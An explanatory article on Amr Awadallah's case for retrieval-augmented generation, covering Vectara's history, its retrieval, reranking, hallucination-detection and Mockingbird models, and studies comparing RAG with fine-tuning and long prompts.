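# Amr Awadallah's case for retrieval-augmented generation as a way to ground language models

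## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and how did Awadallah come to champion it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way to answer questions with a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Software first searches a collection of documents for relevant passages. The language model then writes its answer from those passages instead of relying on what it learned in training. Companies use RAG to let staff and customers ask questions about manuals, contracts and support records that no public model was trained on.

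Amr Awadallah, an engineer and entrepreneur, has argued publicly for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) since 2023. He co-founded Vectara, a Californian company that builds RAG software for businesses, and was its chief executive until at least late 2025. His arguments for RAG therefore also promote his company's product.

### Why a fluent model can be wrong

A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute how probable each possible next word is. Its developers train it by running it over an enormous body of writing and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, until its predictions improve. This training also stores facts in the weights. For example, a model trained on thousands of pages about Paris will give the Louvre's location correctly. In *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented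 Generation*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) cite evidence that such facts are stored in the connections of the network's large feedforward layers. Information stored in a model's weights is usually called parametric knowledge.

A language model that relies on parametric knowledge can hallucinate, which means it makes a statement that is false or that its source does not support. Awadallah explained in an interview with VentureBeat (2023) that the model has compressed a vast amount of information, and so can generate an answer that is not true. Similarly, a heavily compressed photograph keeps the broad shapes but loses the lettering on a street sign, and software that enlarges the picture has to fill in lettering that looks right. A model keeps what its training text repeated often, plus the general form of nearly everything else. When a question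 depends on a detail that was lost, the model still computes the most probable continuation, with a date where a date belongs and a surname where a surname belongs, so the sentence reads as smoothly as a true one.

Compression is only part of the reason models hallucinate. Jurafsky and Martin also cite work in which models gave wrong answers even though the right fact was in their weights, because the layers that held it failed to recall it. A model's tone doesn't help readers much in spotting errors, because models often state badly wrong answers with complete certainty. The textbook also cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, in which models hallucinated on 69% to 88% of legal questions, such as those about particular cases. The study tested old models, so it is weak evidence of the current rate.

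Even with perfect recall, a model would have no parametric knowledge of documents that were never in its training data, which probably include most companies' internal files. It would also be missing anything that changed after its training stopped.

### One question, step by step

Suppose an employee asks their company's chatbot, "How many weeks of paid leave do I get if I adopt a child?" The company's handbook allows sixteen weeks, under the heading "Parental leave". A general-purpose model wasn't trained on this handbook. Using only its weights, it might well answer "twelve", a number that appears often in writing about American leave law.

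Before anyone asks a question, RAG software splits the handbook and the company's other documents into short passages. Jurafsky and Martin give 100 tokens, which is somewhat fewer than 100 words, as a typical length. A second model, the encoder, converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The software stores these lists in an index, along with each passage's source document and page number.

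When the question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the software scores every passage by how well its list of numbers matches the question's. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but here is an example with three. If the question is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and the passage on parental leave is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), the score is 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94. A passage on parking permits, at (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), scores 0.26. Embeddings can match "adopt a child" to "parental leave" even though the phrases have no words in common, while older keyword search needs the question and the document to share words.

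The software keeps the few best passages. Here they might be the leave clause, a rule that staff must have worked at the company for a year, and a paragraph on giving notice. The software puts all three into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". Everything has to fit into the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. The model then replies that the leave is sixteen weeks, provided that the employee has been there a year. The system cites the handbook page, which the employee can open and read.

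Jurafsky and Martin express the last step as a probability, and the notation shows how little has changed inside the model. Without retrieval, the model picks each word *xᵢ* of its answer according to

p(*xᵢ* | *q*, *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*),

the probability of that word given the question *q* and the words of the answer so far. With retrieval, the expression becomes

p(*xᵢ* | *R(q)*, *q*, *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*),

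where *R(q)* stands for the retrieved passages. The weights are the same in both cases. The handbook clause in the prompt makes "sixteen" far more probable than "twelve", but it does not make "twelve" impossible.

Updating the system means updating the index. If the company raises the allowance, someone loads the new page and the next answer can reflect it. Awadallah told VentureBeat that on Vectara's platform this took "a few seconds". The model's weights don't change, so the article was speaking loosely when it described this as the model continuously learning from new data.

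Grounding means tying an answer to supplied sources in this way, so that a reader can check each claim against them. A grounded answer can still be false. In the leave question, if the index still holds an old handbook that allowed ten weeks, "ten weeks" is grounded but false, while "sixteen weeks" is true but has no support in the source. This is why the two senses of hallucination have to be kept separate. Jurafsky and Martin define hallucination by the facts of the world, whereas Vectara's detection software tests whether an answer is consistent with the supplied evidence, according to the conference page for *Enterprise Deep Research* (2025), a talk by Mendelevitch, a Vectara employee.

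### From search engines to "action engines"

Awadallah worked on search and company data long before he worked on language models. His first start-up, Aptivia, was a search engine for product information, according to FPV Ventures' *Amr Awadallah*, a profile by one of his investors. Yahoo bought it, and he worked there from 2000 to 2008, building the systems that analysed the company's data. In 2008 he co-founded Cloudera, which sold software for storing and analysing very large collections of business data, and he was its chief technology officer for 11 years.

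Doha Forum's speaker biography, *Amr Awadallah*, credits him with distinguishing "schema-on-write" from "schema-on-read" during that period. In schema-on-write, the older approach, engineers fit data into a fixed structure when they store it, whereas schema-on-read lets them store it raw and structure it only when somebody has a question. RAG reflects a loosely similar preference for leaving a company's material as it is and selecting from it when someone asks a question.

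Awadallah joined Google in November 2019 and became vice president of developer relations for its cloud business. Google had an experimental chatbot, Meena, which he recalled in an interview with Se (2025) was already as good as ChatGPT "in many ways" two years before ChatGPT's release. He said that he and his co-founders therefore expected fluent machine-written text to arrive anyway, and concentrated on finding the right passages. This is a founder's account after the event, but the order in which Vectara's products appeared supports it.

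The retrieval expertise came largely from Amin Ahmad, who founded Vectara with Awadallah and Tallat Shafaat in 2020. Ahmad had spent ten years at Google Research, where, by Vectara's account, he led the development of question-answering and neural retrieval systems used in several Google products. VentureBeat traced Vectara's original retrieval engine to his 2019 research there, published as *Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder for Semantic Retrieval*. Such an encoder turns sentences from several languages into embeddings that a search system can compare, which is the step required in the leave example.

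Vectara launched its first product on 12 October 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The announcement, listed in GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases*, described it as "neural search as a service". The product searched by meaning and returned a list of results for the user to read through. On 30 May 2023, Vectara added a feature called "Grounded Generation", which produced written answers. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI search platform Vectara raises $28M to reduce 'hallucinations'* (2023) explained that the feature added retrieved company data to the prompt instead of training the model on the customer's documents. Vectara promised that it "dramatically reduces hallucinations" and would allow chatbots "that don't lie", though the second promise went well beyond what the technique could deliver.

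On the same day, Vectara closed a seed round of $28.5 million, led by the venture firm Race Capital. It had already announced $20 million of that in October 2022. By July 2024 it was selling "RAG as a Service", aimed at regulated industries such as health, law and finance. It then raised another $25 million in a Series A round led by FPV Ventures and Race Capital, bringing the total to $53.5 million, and introduced Mockingbird, a language model it had fine-tuned (trained further) for RAG.

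Awadallah told VentureBeat in 2023 that ChatGPT had shown that people do not want a list of links: "just give me the answer itself". In his view, search engines were giving way to answer engines. If the answers became "truly accurate", those could give way to "action engines", software that carries out a task for the user. Accuracy matters more when software acts on an answer, because it may send a payment or change a record before a person can catch the mistake.

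Vectara developed in line with the forecast. By 2025 it was selling AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, and late that year it released a checker for the tools that an agent proposes to use. Retrieval had become one part of a larger system of controls. In a statement carried by BriefGlance's *Vectara Tackles AI's 95% Failure Rate with New Guardian Agent*, Awadallah said that without an overarching "operating system" for accuracy, reliability and security, an agentic system could hardly deliver on its promises. His biography for a conference on 6–9 April 2026, HumanX's *Amr Awadallah*, described Vectara's purpose as helping organisations to create agents and assistants for business while reducing the risks of hallucinations and security leaks.

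That biography still gave his title as chief executive. Later the same month, Vectara's newsletter, *The Enterprise Agent Brief April 2026* (2026), listed Shafaat in that role. The company has also narrowed its business, and its home page now presents it as an "Enterprise AI Platform for Semiconductor" companies, with agents that help chip engineers trace faults and that cite their sources. The page still lists "grounded generation" among its functions. Vectara's *Careers and culture* still describes the founders' ambition to turn search into answers and then into action.

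### Who invented it

Vectara has described its own part in the history of RAG rather generously. In *New Release*, the blog post introducing Grounded Generation, the company wrote that "as a pioneer" it had "coined the term", while acknowledging that most people said retrieval-augmented generation. Vectara's *About us* went beyond claiming a product name, and as of August 2026 still credited the company with having "pioneered" RAG itself.

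Awadallah's own account is more modest and more historically accurate. He had written a LinkedIn post on who invented RAG, and when Se asked him about it in 2025, he said that some start-ups and individuals were wrongly claiming the invention. He credited researchers in information retrieval and natural language understanding, going back to the 1960s. His example was BASEBALL, a 1961 program that answered typed questions about American baseball, such as how many games the Yankees played in July, by looking up stored records.

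The technique got its current name in 2020, when Patrick Lewis and colleagues published *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a retriever for Wikipedia passages to a text generator and trained the two together. The basic version that Jurafsky and Martin describe doesn't need this training, because it puts the passages in the prompt of an off-the-shelf model. Vectara added generated answers to its search product three years after the Lewis paper, so "pioneered" can apply at most to selling the technique as a packaged service.

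BASEBALL is only a distant ancestor of retrieval-augmented generation. Awadallah acknowledged that programs of that era assembled their replies from templates and sentence fragments, while a modern model writes fluent text to suit the context. He takes from the old systems the practice of first retrieving the right facts and then reasoning from them, which he compares to the way people operate.

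## Why does he prefer retrieval to fine-tuning and to very long prompts?

A company can get a language model to answer from its own documents without retrieval by fine-tuning the model to store the facts in its weights, or by pasting all the documents into the context window with every question. Awadallah argued against both in his 2025 interview with Se. His argument against using fine-tuning to store facts holds up well. His cost argument against long prompts is also still strong, but models have become much better at using such prompts.

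### Keeping memory apart from reasoning

Awadallah argues mainly that RAG "separates memory from reasoning". He compares it to an open-book exam in which an assistant highlights exactly the right sentence. The student still has to think, but doesn't have to memorise the book.

The comparison assumes a perfect assistant. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of conversational agents that have to consult a body of documents, suggests how much one would help. Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 12.9% of tasks when it found documents by comparing embeddings, and 33.3% when the researchers put the right documents straight into its prompt. Highlighting the right text therefore helps a great deal, though an ordinary retriever often fails to do it, and the model still failed two thirds of the tasks when it had the right documents.

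Fine-tuning is a poor way to store facts that change. With RAG, the model can use a new document as soon as it is indexed, which Awadallah said in 2023 happens within seconds. A fine-tuned model needs another training run and, as Progress' *RAG vs Fine-Tuning* points out, another evaluation. It also cannot cite the page that a fact came from. Plushcap's summary of a Vectara post adds the risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new material damages what the model knew before. These arguments come from software vendors, but most follow from how the techniques work. RAG is no better than long prompts at keeping facts current, because someone can paste in a new page just as quickly.

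Some researchers want to put documents into a model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk by Qingyao Ai on "Parametric RAG", which converts documents into additions to the model's feedforward layers. Ai said that this method shortens the prompt and lets the model use the documents as it uses the knowledge already in its weights, and that it works even better when the prompt also includes passages. Ben Clavié sides with Awadallah in hamel.dev's *Beyond Naive RAG*, arguing that a model's limited weights should be used for intelligence rather than one-off facts.

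Awadallah accepts fine-tuning for behaviour. In the Stack Overflow Podcast episode *How do you fact-check an AI?* (2025), he said that Vectara fine-tuned Mockingbird to hold back when it lacks the answer. Oracle's *RAG vs. Fine-Tuning* describes a similar combination, in which a model trained on a specialist field answers from retrieved documents.

### Finding facts in a long prompt

Awadallah told Se that models can find one or two useful facts in a long prompt but are "not great at finding multiple relevant facts all at once". He added that they attend more to the beginning and end than to the middle. The second point comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues. They moved the passage containing the answer to different places in the prompt, and accuracy dropped when the passage was in the middle.

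The results of later comparisons depended heavily on the model. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes two. In one, a version of Llama 2 with a small context window and simple retrieval matched one that had a window four times as large and received the full document. In the other, GPT-4 did better with entire documents than with retrieval on several benchmarks, but needed far more input.

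In three studies of newer models, supplying the full text usually worked better than retrieval. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels, after removing any question that a leading model could answer from memory. When the book fitted into the context window, supplying all of it beat a single round of retrieval by 10.9 percentage points on average. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 162 safety questions about three factory machines, with either the complete manuals or retrieved passages. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches across models of very different sizes, with a reranker to improve the retrieved passages.

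| Study and material | Model | Full text, correct | One round of retrieval, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, novels | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% | 50.1% |
| Same | GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| Same | GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Hamilton and colleagues, machine manuals | GPT-5.4 mini and nano | 73.1% | 65.4% |
| Chen and colleagues, mixed long documents | Qwen3-235B | 52% | 45% |
| Same | Qwen3-1.7B | 28% | 34% |

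Awadallah's description didn't fit the best models even when he gave the interview, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were already available. Gemini 2.5 Pro was as accurate on the longest novels as on the shorter ones. His description still fits weaker models, such as Qwen3-1.7B, which did better with selected passages.

The novel test put retrieval at a disadvantage because the software fetched only three 512-token passages from books that averaged more than 250,000 tokens, and it used no reranker. When the models could search up to eight times, the advantage of full text shrank to 4.4 points. Accuracy fell with every method when Du and colleagues added the longer books to the shortest ones, by 6.3 points with full text and by 6.8 with a single retrieval.

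Questions that need several facts are a problem for retrieval too. Hamilton and colleagues describe a worker who asks what happens if a robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its safety limit is 200. The answer combines the definition of the limit, the way the robot stops and the control system's response. If the retriever finds only one or two of these, the model lacks the rest, whereas the full manual contains them all.

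However, when Chen and colleagues graded answers from 0 to 4 on another benchmark, full text gave the larger models a better answer than retrieval on only 34% to 40% of questions. They then had a model choose the method for each question from easily obtained clues, such as the document's type and length. Qwen3-235B scored 3.47 this way, using the full text for 29% of questions, compared with 3.46 when it always had the full text.

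*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared retrieved text with randomly sampled long prompts at matched token budgets, and also found that neither was better in general. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models tended to do better with the long prompts, GPT-5 did about equally well with both, and o3-mini's results favored one or the other depending on the budget.

One of Awadallah's arguments is that with a larger window "we still have to pick what to give it". This applies however well models handle long prompts. SitePoint (2026) estimates that a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 3,000 pages. By mid-2026 several models accepted about that much, which is plenty for a set of manuals but not for a large company's whole archive.

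### What a long prompt costs

Awadallah told Se that the cost of a prompt grows with the square of its length, so that "if you double the number of words, you quadruple the cost". He said the cost of retrieval grows at around log *N*. He is right that retrieval is much cheaper, but both figures need correcting.

Take a prompt of 200,000 words and a selection of 2,000 words from the same documents. The long prompt has 100 times as many words, so on Awadallah's rule it would need 100², or 10,000, times as much computation. Only one part of the model's work grows like that, however. In the attention step, the model relates each word to the words before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The feedforward layers process each word separately, and their work merely doubles. The total for a prompt of *N* words is therefore closer to

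*C(N)* = *aN* + *bN*²,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the two parts are equal at 100,000 words. If we count *N* in hundreds of thousands of words, the cost is *N* + *N*². The long prompt then costs 2 + 4 = 6 units and the short one 0.02 + 0.0004 = 0.0204, a ratio of about 290. Doubling the short prompt would roughly double its cost, while doubling the long one would multiply it by 3.3. Awadallah's "quadruple" is the limit for extremely long prompts.

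Customers usually pay by the token, which brings the difference down further. Hamilton and colleagues put the price of GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens. At three words to four tokens, the 200,000 words cost about 20 cents per question and the 2,000 words about a fifth of a cent. In their own experiment, the full manuals took up 29 times as many tokens as the retrieved passages and cost 26 times as much. If cost rose with the square of the number of tokens, the manuals would have cost about 870 times as much. Awadallah also said that retrieval was faster, but Hamilton and colleagues found no significant difference in response time.

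The *N* in "log *N*" is the number of passages in the index, whereas the *N* in *N*² is the number of words in the prompt. Some indexes arrange passages so that a search can skip nearly all of them. Doubling such a collection from one million passages to two million might add one step to a search of about twenty. Scoring every passage, as in the parental leave example, takes twice as long when the collection doubles. With either method, the model still has to process the selected passages, which takes the usual amount of computation for a prompt of that length.

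Prompt caching also narrows the gap. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for a block of text and reuses them for later questions about the same text. The model then only processes the new words and relates them to the stored ones, so the extra work per question grows in proportion to the stored text, not its square. SitePoint lists cached input for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, at a quarter of the normal price. At that discount, the 200,000 words would cost 25 times as much as the selection instead of 100 times. Caching works best when many people ask about one stable set of documents, and helps less when the documents keep changing or each employee has access to a different set.

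### Who may see which document

Awadallah argues that retrieval improves security because the system can remove sensitive material before the model receives it. If an engineer asks about colleagues' salaries, the software checks the engineer's permissions and drops the payroll passages. The model then can't leak those passages, however cleverly the engineer words the question. This is much safer than giving a model the payroll file and instructing it not to reveal the contents, because models don't always follow instructions.

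The access-control argument works well against fine-tuning, because every user of a fine-tuned model queries the same weights, and software cannot hide one fact in them from one employee. It is weaker against long prompts, because the protection comes from a permission check, which a company can also run before it pastes in whole documents. Awadallah obscured the role of this check when he told Se that information "never even reaches the model unless it's relevant". Payroll records are relevant to a question about salaries, so a search for relevance alone would fetch them.

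The check also relies on correct permissions. If somebody has marked the payroll file as open to all staff, the software will let it through. Even with correct permissions, the check will pass a document that is out of date or contains text planted to mislead the model.

Awadallah accepts that sources can be bad. He told The Stack Overflow Podcast about Google's search AI advising someone to glue the cheese to a pizza. He traced the advice to a joke on Reddit and called it "a data lineage issue", not a hallucination. He also warned that people might upload something "nefarious". His remedy is to link each sentence of an answer to its source so that someone can find and correct the mistake, but this only helps with later answers if somebody notices the first error.

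### Is RAG dead?

As context windows grew, some developers began saying that RAG was dead. Awadallah told Se that "nobody serious in the industry says that". He said that anyone deploying AI over their company's data was using RAG, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. He gave the example of ChatGPT's connectors, which fetch a few relevant files from a user's Google Drive.

He was using a broad definition of RAG. He joked that it would be called "VAG" if it meant only vector search, which compares embeddings. He also counts lookups in graph databases such as Neo4j, document databases such as MongoDB, and the SQL databases that hold a company's tables. hamel.dev's *Q* defines RAG just as broadly. Under this definition, nearly any system that looks something up before answering is RAG. It excludes only systems that answer from their weights or take in whole documents without a search,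 so Awadallah's claim is close to true by definition.

Serious organisations do build systems that take in whole documents. The team behind Pair, an AI tool for Singapore's public servants, explained in *Beyond RAG* why it chose long prompts. The team still considered RAG effective for targeted searches, but "no longer the default answer for every task". It did not call RAG dead, but its choice contradicts Awadallah's claim that everyone uses RAG.

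Most of the dispute is about one form of RAG, the standard pipeline of 2023, which searches a vector database of embeddings once per question. AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), a developer's blog post, announces "the end of the mandatory vector DB". Even defenders of RAG have conceded much of this. In *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, Husain and Clavié (2025) wrote that the oversimplified 2023 version "deserves the criticism", but insisted that retrieval itself mattered more than ever.

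The main rival to that pipeline is now an agent that does its own searching. It opens files, looks for a word, reads what it finds and tries again. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus averaged about four steps per question. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared vector search with grep, a program that finds exact strings of text, by giving agents 116 questions about past conversations. Grep was generally more accurate, although scores depended strongly on the software that ran the agent.

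In *τ-Knowledge*, Gemini 3 Pro completed slightly more tasks when it searched the files through a command line (15.7%) than when it used embeddings (12.9%). But command-line search cost $1.23 per task, compared with $0.54 for embeddings, and plain keyword search completed 13.7% of tasks at $0.56 each. An agent therefore doesn't need a vector database, though the extra searching may not be worth the cost. Agents that search the web don't need the company to build an index either, because they use a search engine's.

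Agents are displacing the single lookup, but vector search remains a useful tool for them. The agents in the novel test searched by embeddings and averaged 55.8%, against 48.1% for a single retrieval. Rogut (2026), in *RAG is dead, right??*, describes how the coding tool Cursor makes semantic search one step in an agent's cycle of searching, reading and reasoning. Rogut works for a company that sells a search database, but the novel test supports the same conclusion.

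The organisers of the Dagstuhl seminar asked the researchers, "Will RAG replace ranked search for end users?" The question bears on Awadallah's forecast that answer engines would replace search engines, not on this dispute. Thirty of the 39 participants replied, and 16 said no. The summary by Hagen and colleagues counts 13 who said yes, but their full list has 14, which matches the total. Several of those who said no expected people to still want lists of results when they are looking for a particular website or want to choose their own sources. One who said yes said that RAG "basically entails ranked search" and would just be another interface to it.

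## How does Vectara's platform ground and cite an answer, and what did Mockingbird add?

On Vectara's platform, an embedding model finds passages, a reranker puts them in order, a language model writes the answer, and a detection model checks the answer against the passages. Mockingbird is Vectara's own language model for the writing step. It was small enough for customers to run on their own machines, yet people rated its answers about as highly as GPT-4's in the company's 2024 tests. Vectara claimed more in its advertising than these tests showed.

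### A broken machine in a bottle factory

Awadallah described one customer, a bottle manufacturer, on The Stack Overflow Podcast. When a machine fails, the factory's workers can't repair it, and a technician may take two days to arrive. The company loaded its manuals and repair records, including the diagrams, into Vectara's platform. A worker now photographs the machine, describes the fault and gets back repair instructions. If the software can't provide any, it directs the worker to call the technician.

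He said the app reduced downtime, saved on technicians' fees and taught the workers new skills, but he gave no figures. A buyer would want to know both how often the app proposes a repair and how often that repair works, since an app that always told workers to call the technician would never propose a wrong repair.

To see how the platform handles such a question, suppose that a worker writes, "The lid machine is stuck, code E-217". (The message and the details below are invented.)

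### Finding the right passage

Vectara's embedding model, Boomerang, can embed text in hundreds of languages, according to the company's *Introducing Boomerang*. It can match different words that have the same meaning, such as the worker's "lid machine" and a manual's "capping unit".

Embeddings work less well for codes. They represent meaning, and "E-217" has hardly any, so a passage about E-271 may look almost as relevant. Vectara acknowledged this weakness in 2023 for product numbers, barcodes and unusual names, and added hybrid search to deal with it. Hybrid search also gives each passage a keyword score using BM25, an established formula that scores passages higher when they contain the query's words, especially rare ones.

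A setting between 0 and 1, originally named "lambda", controls how much the keyword score counts. At 0, the default, the platform searches by meaning alone, and at 1 it searches by keywords alone. Vectara's documentation page *Hybrid search* suggests starting at 0.025. An older page, *Combine Neural Search and Keyword Search*, says users often get the best results between 0.01 and 0.1.

The documentation describes the method as interpolating between the two scores but doesn't print a formula. The usual formula for interpolation would be

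score = (1 − λ) × semantic score + λ × keyword score.

Suppose a general page about jammed capping units scores 0.80 for meaning and 2 for keywords, while the entry for E-217 scores 0.70 and 14. With λ at 0, the general page comes first. With λ at 0.025, it scores 0.975 × 0.80 + 0.025 × 2 = 0.83, and the entry for E-217 scores 0.975 × 0.70 + 0.025 × 14 = 1.03, so the entry comes first. This small weight changes the order because BM25 scores often exceed 10, while embedding scores usually stay below 1. If Vectara rescales both scores to the same range first, a weight of 0.025 would do little more than break near-ties.

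Awadallah said on the podcast that vector databases are "very good at recall, very bad at precision". They usually find the useful passages, but also return many useless ones. Vectara's reranker, Slingshot, therefore scores the results again. Vectara describes it as slower than the first search but more accurate. Rerankers generally gain accuracy by processing the question and a passage together, whereas an embedding model has to represent each passage before anyone asks a question. Reranking a whole archive would take too long, so Slingshot scores only the passages the first search found and can't recover any it missed.

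Customers can add their own ranking rules. Awadallah's examples were ranking last month's HR policy above last year's and trusting one colleague's documents more than another's. Customers can also chain several steps, for example by reducing repetition among the passages, running Slingshot and then moving the newest results up. But a rule that always puts the factory's newest manual first could push down the older manual the worker needs, if the newest one covers a different model of capping unit.

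### Writing, citing and checking the answer

The platform numbers the best passages and puts them in the prompt. According to Vectara's *Mockingbird*, the documentation for the first version of the model, the default prompt instructs the model to use only the supplied results, cite them by number, and reply "No result found" if the results aren't valid. For E-217, the worker might get instructions to switch off the machine, clear the chute and press reset, with a citation after each step.

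Awadallah said that the platform's source links lead to the exact sentence in a document. Vectara's *Citations in Search and Retrieval* describes numbered citations that each point to one search result, so a link's precision depends on the length of the retrieved passage. Developers can turn the numbers into links that show a document's title and page, or switch citations off. The language model generates the numbers as part of its text, so it can get them wrong like anything else it writes.

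HHEM, Vectara's detection model, then compares the answer with the passages and gives it a factual consistency score between 0 and 1. Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation* explains the score as a probability, so 0.95 means a 95% chance that the answer contains nothing unsupported. On the podcast, Awadallah instead described it as a measure, calculated for each sentence, of how far the answer strays from the facts.

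The difference matters when a customer decides which answers to accept. Vectara suggests 0.5 as an initial threshold. If the score is an accurate probability, about 40 of every 100 answers that score 0.6 contain something the sources don't support. Some of these errors will be trivial, but a factory would probably want a much higher threshold for repair instructions.

The factory's app could therefore send a worker to the technician either when the model found no answer in the passages or when the score was too low. Awadallah didn't say how the customer set this up.

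### How Vectara trained Mockingbird

Vectara's platform can use other companies' language models to write answers, but Vectara also released its own, Mockingbird, on 16 July 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Vectara raises $25M, debuts new RAG-optimized Mockingbird model*, 2024). Mockingbird has fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights), according to Vectara's *Deep Dive Into Mockingbird*, so it costs less to run than a larger model.

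More than half of the training effort went into preparing examples that resembled real search results. Some passages were irrelevant, some answers required several passages, and some questions had no answer in the results. The examples covered many subjects and languages, and their answers cited sources. Vectara doesn't list contradictory passages, such as those from two editions of a manual, among the difficulties. The platform's ranking rules can help there by putting the right edition first.

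On The Stack Overflow Podcast, Awadallah compared most language models to students taking a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers, so it is always worth guessing. He said Vectara retrained its model with a penalty for wrong answers so that it avoids answering questions it would have to guess at.

A simple scoring rule shows why this could work. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is better than abstaining only when

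*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. When the penalty *c* is 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and when *c* is 4, more than 80%. The drawback of the heavier penalty is that the model would decline a question it had a 75% chance of getting right. Vectara's technical post describes the training data but not the penalty, so Awadallah is the only source for the penalty.

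He has also named two different base models for this fine-tuning. On the podcast he named Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In his interview with Se, also in 2025, he said, "we were using LLaMA 2 at the time", referring to Meta's model. The words "at the time" suggest that Vectara began with Llama 2 and later switched to Qwen. But he didn't link either model to a version of Mockingbird, and Vectara's launch posts for the first two versions don't name a base model. Size doesn't identify the base model either, because both families include models of about 7 billion parameters.

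### Structured output and private servers

Vectara also trained Mockingbird to produce JSON, a format that other software can read. If the factory's app had to book a technician, for example, the booking system would need the machine's number and the urgency in separate labelled fields. Awadallah told VentureBeat at the launch that agents need this kind of output to call other programs.

Software can force any model to follow a format by blocking each word or symbol that would break it. Vectara's engineers found that this worked much better on a model they had already trained on thousands of difficult JSON examples. Their test checked whether the output was valid JSON with the required fields, but not whether the values were right, so a booking for the wrong machine would have passed.

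Customers can run Mockingbird in their own data centre or in a private section of a cloud provider's servers, so their documents never go to an outside model provider. This matters to a bank or hospital regardless of how Mockingbird compares with GPT-4. Companies can get the same benefit by hosting Llama, Qwen or other models with downloadable weights on their own servers.

### What the launch tests measured

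Vectara's *Mockingbird is a RAG-Specific LLM that Beats GPT 4, Gemini 1.5 Pro* reports a BERT F1 score of 0.86 for Mockingbird, 26% above GPT-4 and 23% above Gemini 1.5 Pro. If those are relative differences, GPT-4 scored about 0.68 and Gemini about 0.70.

BERT F1 measures how similar a model's answer is to a reference answer. The software turns the words of both texts into embeddings and finds each word's closest match in the other text. Precision, *P*, is the average similarity of these matches for the words in the model's answer, and recall, *R*, is the average for the words in the reference. The F1 score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

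An answer with a high score resembles the reference in meaning, which is some evidence of quality, but it can still be wrong. If the manual says to tighten a bolt to 12 newton-metres and the model writes 21, nearly every word still matches. A correct answer can also lose points because it is longer than the reference or adds a sensible warning. Part of Mockingbird's lead may come from style, since Vectara had trained it to write cited summaries of search results and the reference answers were also cited summaries.

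Vectara's engineers acknowledged that automatic scores were imperfect and asked people to compare Mockingbird with GPT-4. The raters saw pairs of answers without the models' names and scored them from 1 to 3. Vectara reported a very small lead for Mockingbird that was not statistically significant. The two models also had essentially the same hallucination rate, as measured by HHEM.

In its launch post, Vectara nevertheless said that Mockingbird had "exceeded GPT-4 in quality evaluations" by people. The technical results support only the more modest claim that a small model on a company's own servers could match GPT-4 at answering from search results, which would still interest a buyer.

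The engineers tested citations separately, using precision and recall in a different sense. For example, the reference answer might cite passages 1, 3, 4 and 7, while the model cites 1, 3 and 5.

- **Citation precision** is the share of the model's citations that are relevant. Here it is 2 out of 3, or 67%.
- **Citation recall** is the share of the reference's citations that the model also gives. Here it is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

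Vectara reported that Mockingbird beat every competitor on citations, though GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close on recall. Awadallah told VentureBeat that Mockingbird was trained to give "all of the possible citations", which favours recall. The default prompt instead favours precision, because it calls for only the most relevant results.

These measures show whether a model picked the right passages, but not whether it attached them to the right sentences. If it swapped the citations for two repair steps, its precision and recall wouldn't change. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether a model cites the right document, whether it finds the right stretch of text there, and whether that text supports the claim. A worker who follows a citation to check a repair needs the model to get all three right.

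### Later versions and the platform in late 2026

Vectara released Mockingbird 2 in April 2025. It supports seven languages in any combination, so it can take a question in Chinese, read English documents and answer in Arabic. The first version worked best when the answer was in the same language as the documents.

Vectara's *Introducing Mockingbird 2* reports a test of 60 questions for each of the seven answer languages, with the languages of the questions and documents chosen at random. Vectara measured how many of the key facts needed for a good answer each response contained, and Mockingbird 2 did better than the original in every language. This measure tests content more directly than BERT F1, but it doesn't detect made-up claims, and Vectara compared only its own two models.

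In the same post, Vectara reported a hallucination rate of 0.9% for "Mockingbird-2-Echo", which combines Mockingbird 2 with a second model that corrects unsupported statements. That placed it behind only three much larger models on the version of Vectara's leaderboard in use at the time. On the podcast, Awadallah gave a rate of around 0.8% for Mockingbird with good retrieval and ranking, before any detection step. Vectara's published figure was slightly higher, even with the correction model.

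The newest version, Mockingbird V3 MM, is multimodal, meaning it handles more than text. Vectara built it for agents that answer chip engineers' questions from sources and work through multi-step engineering tasks.

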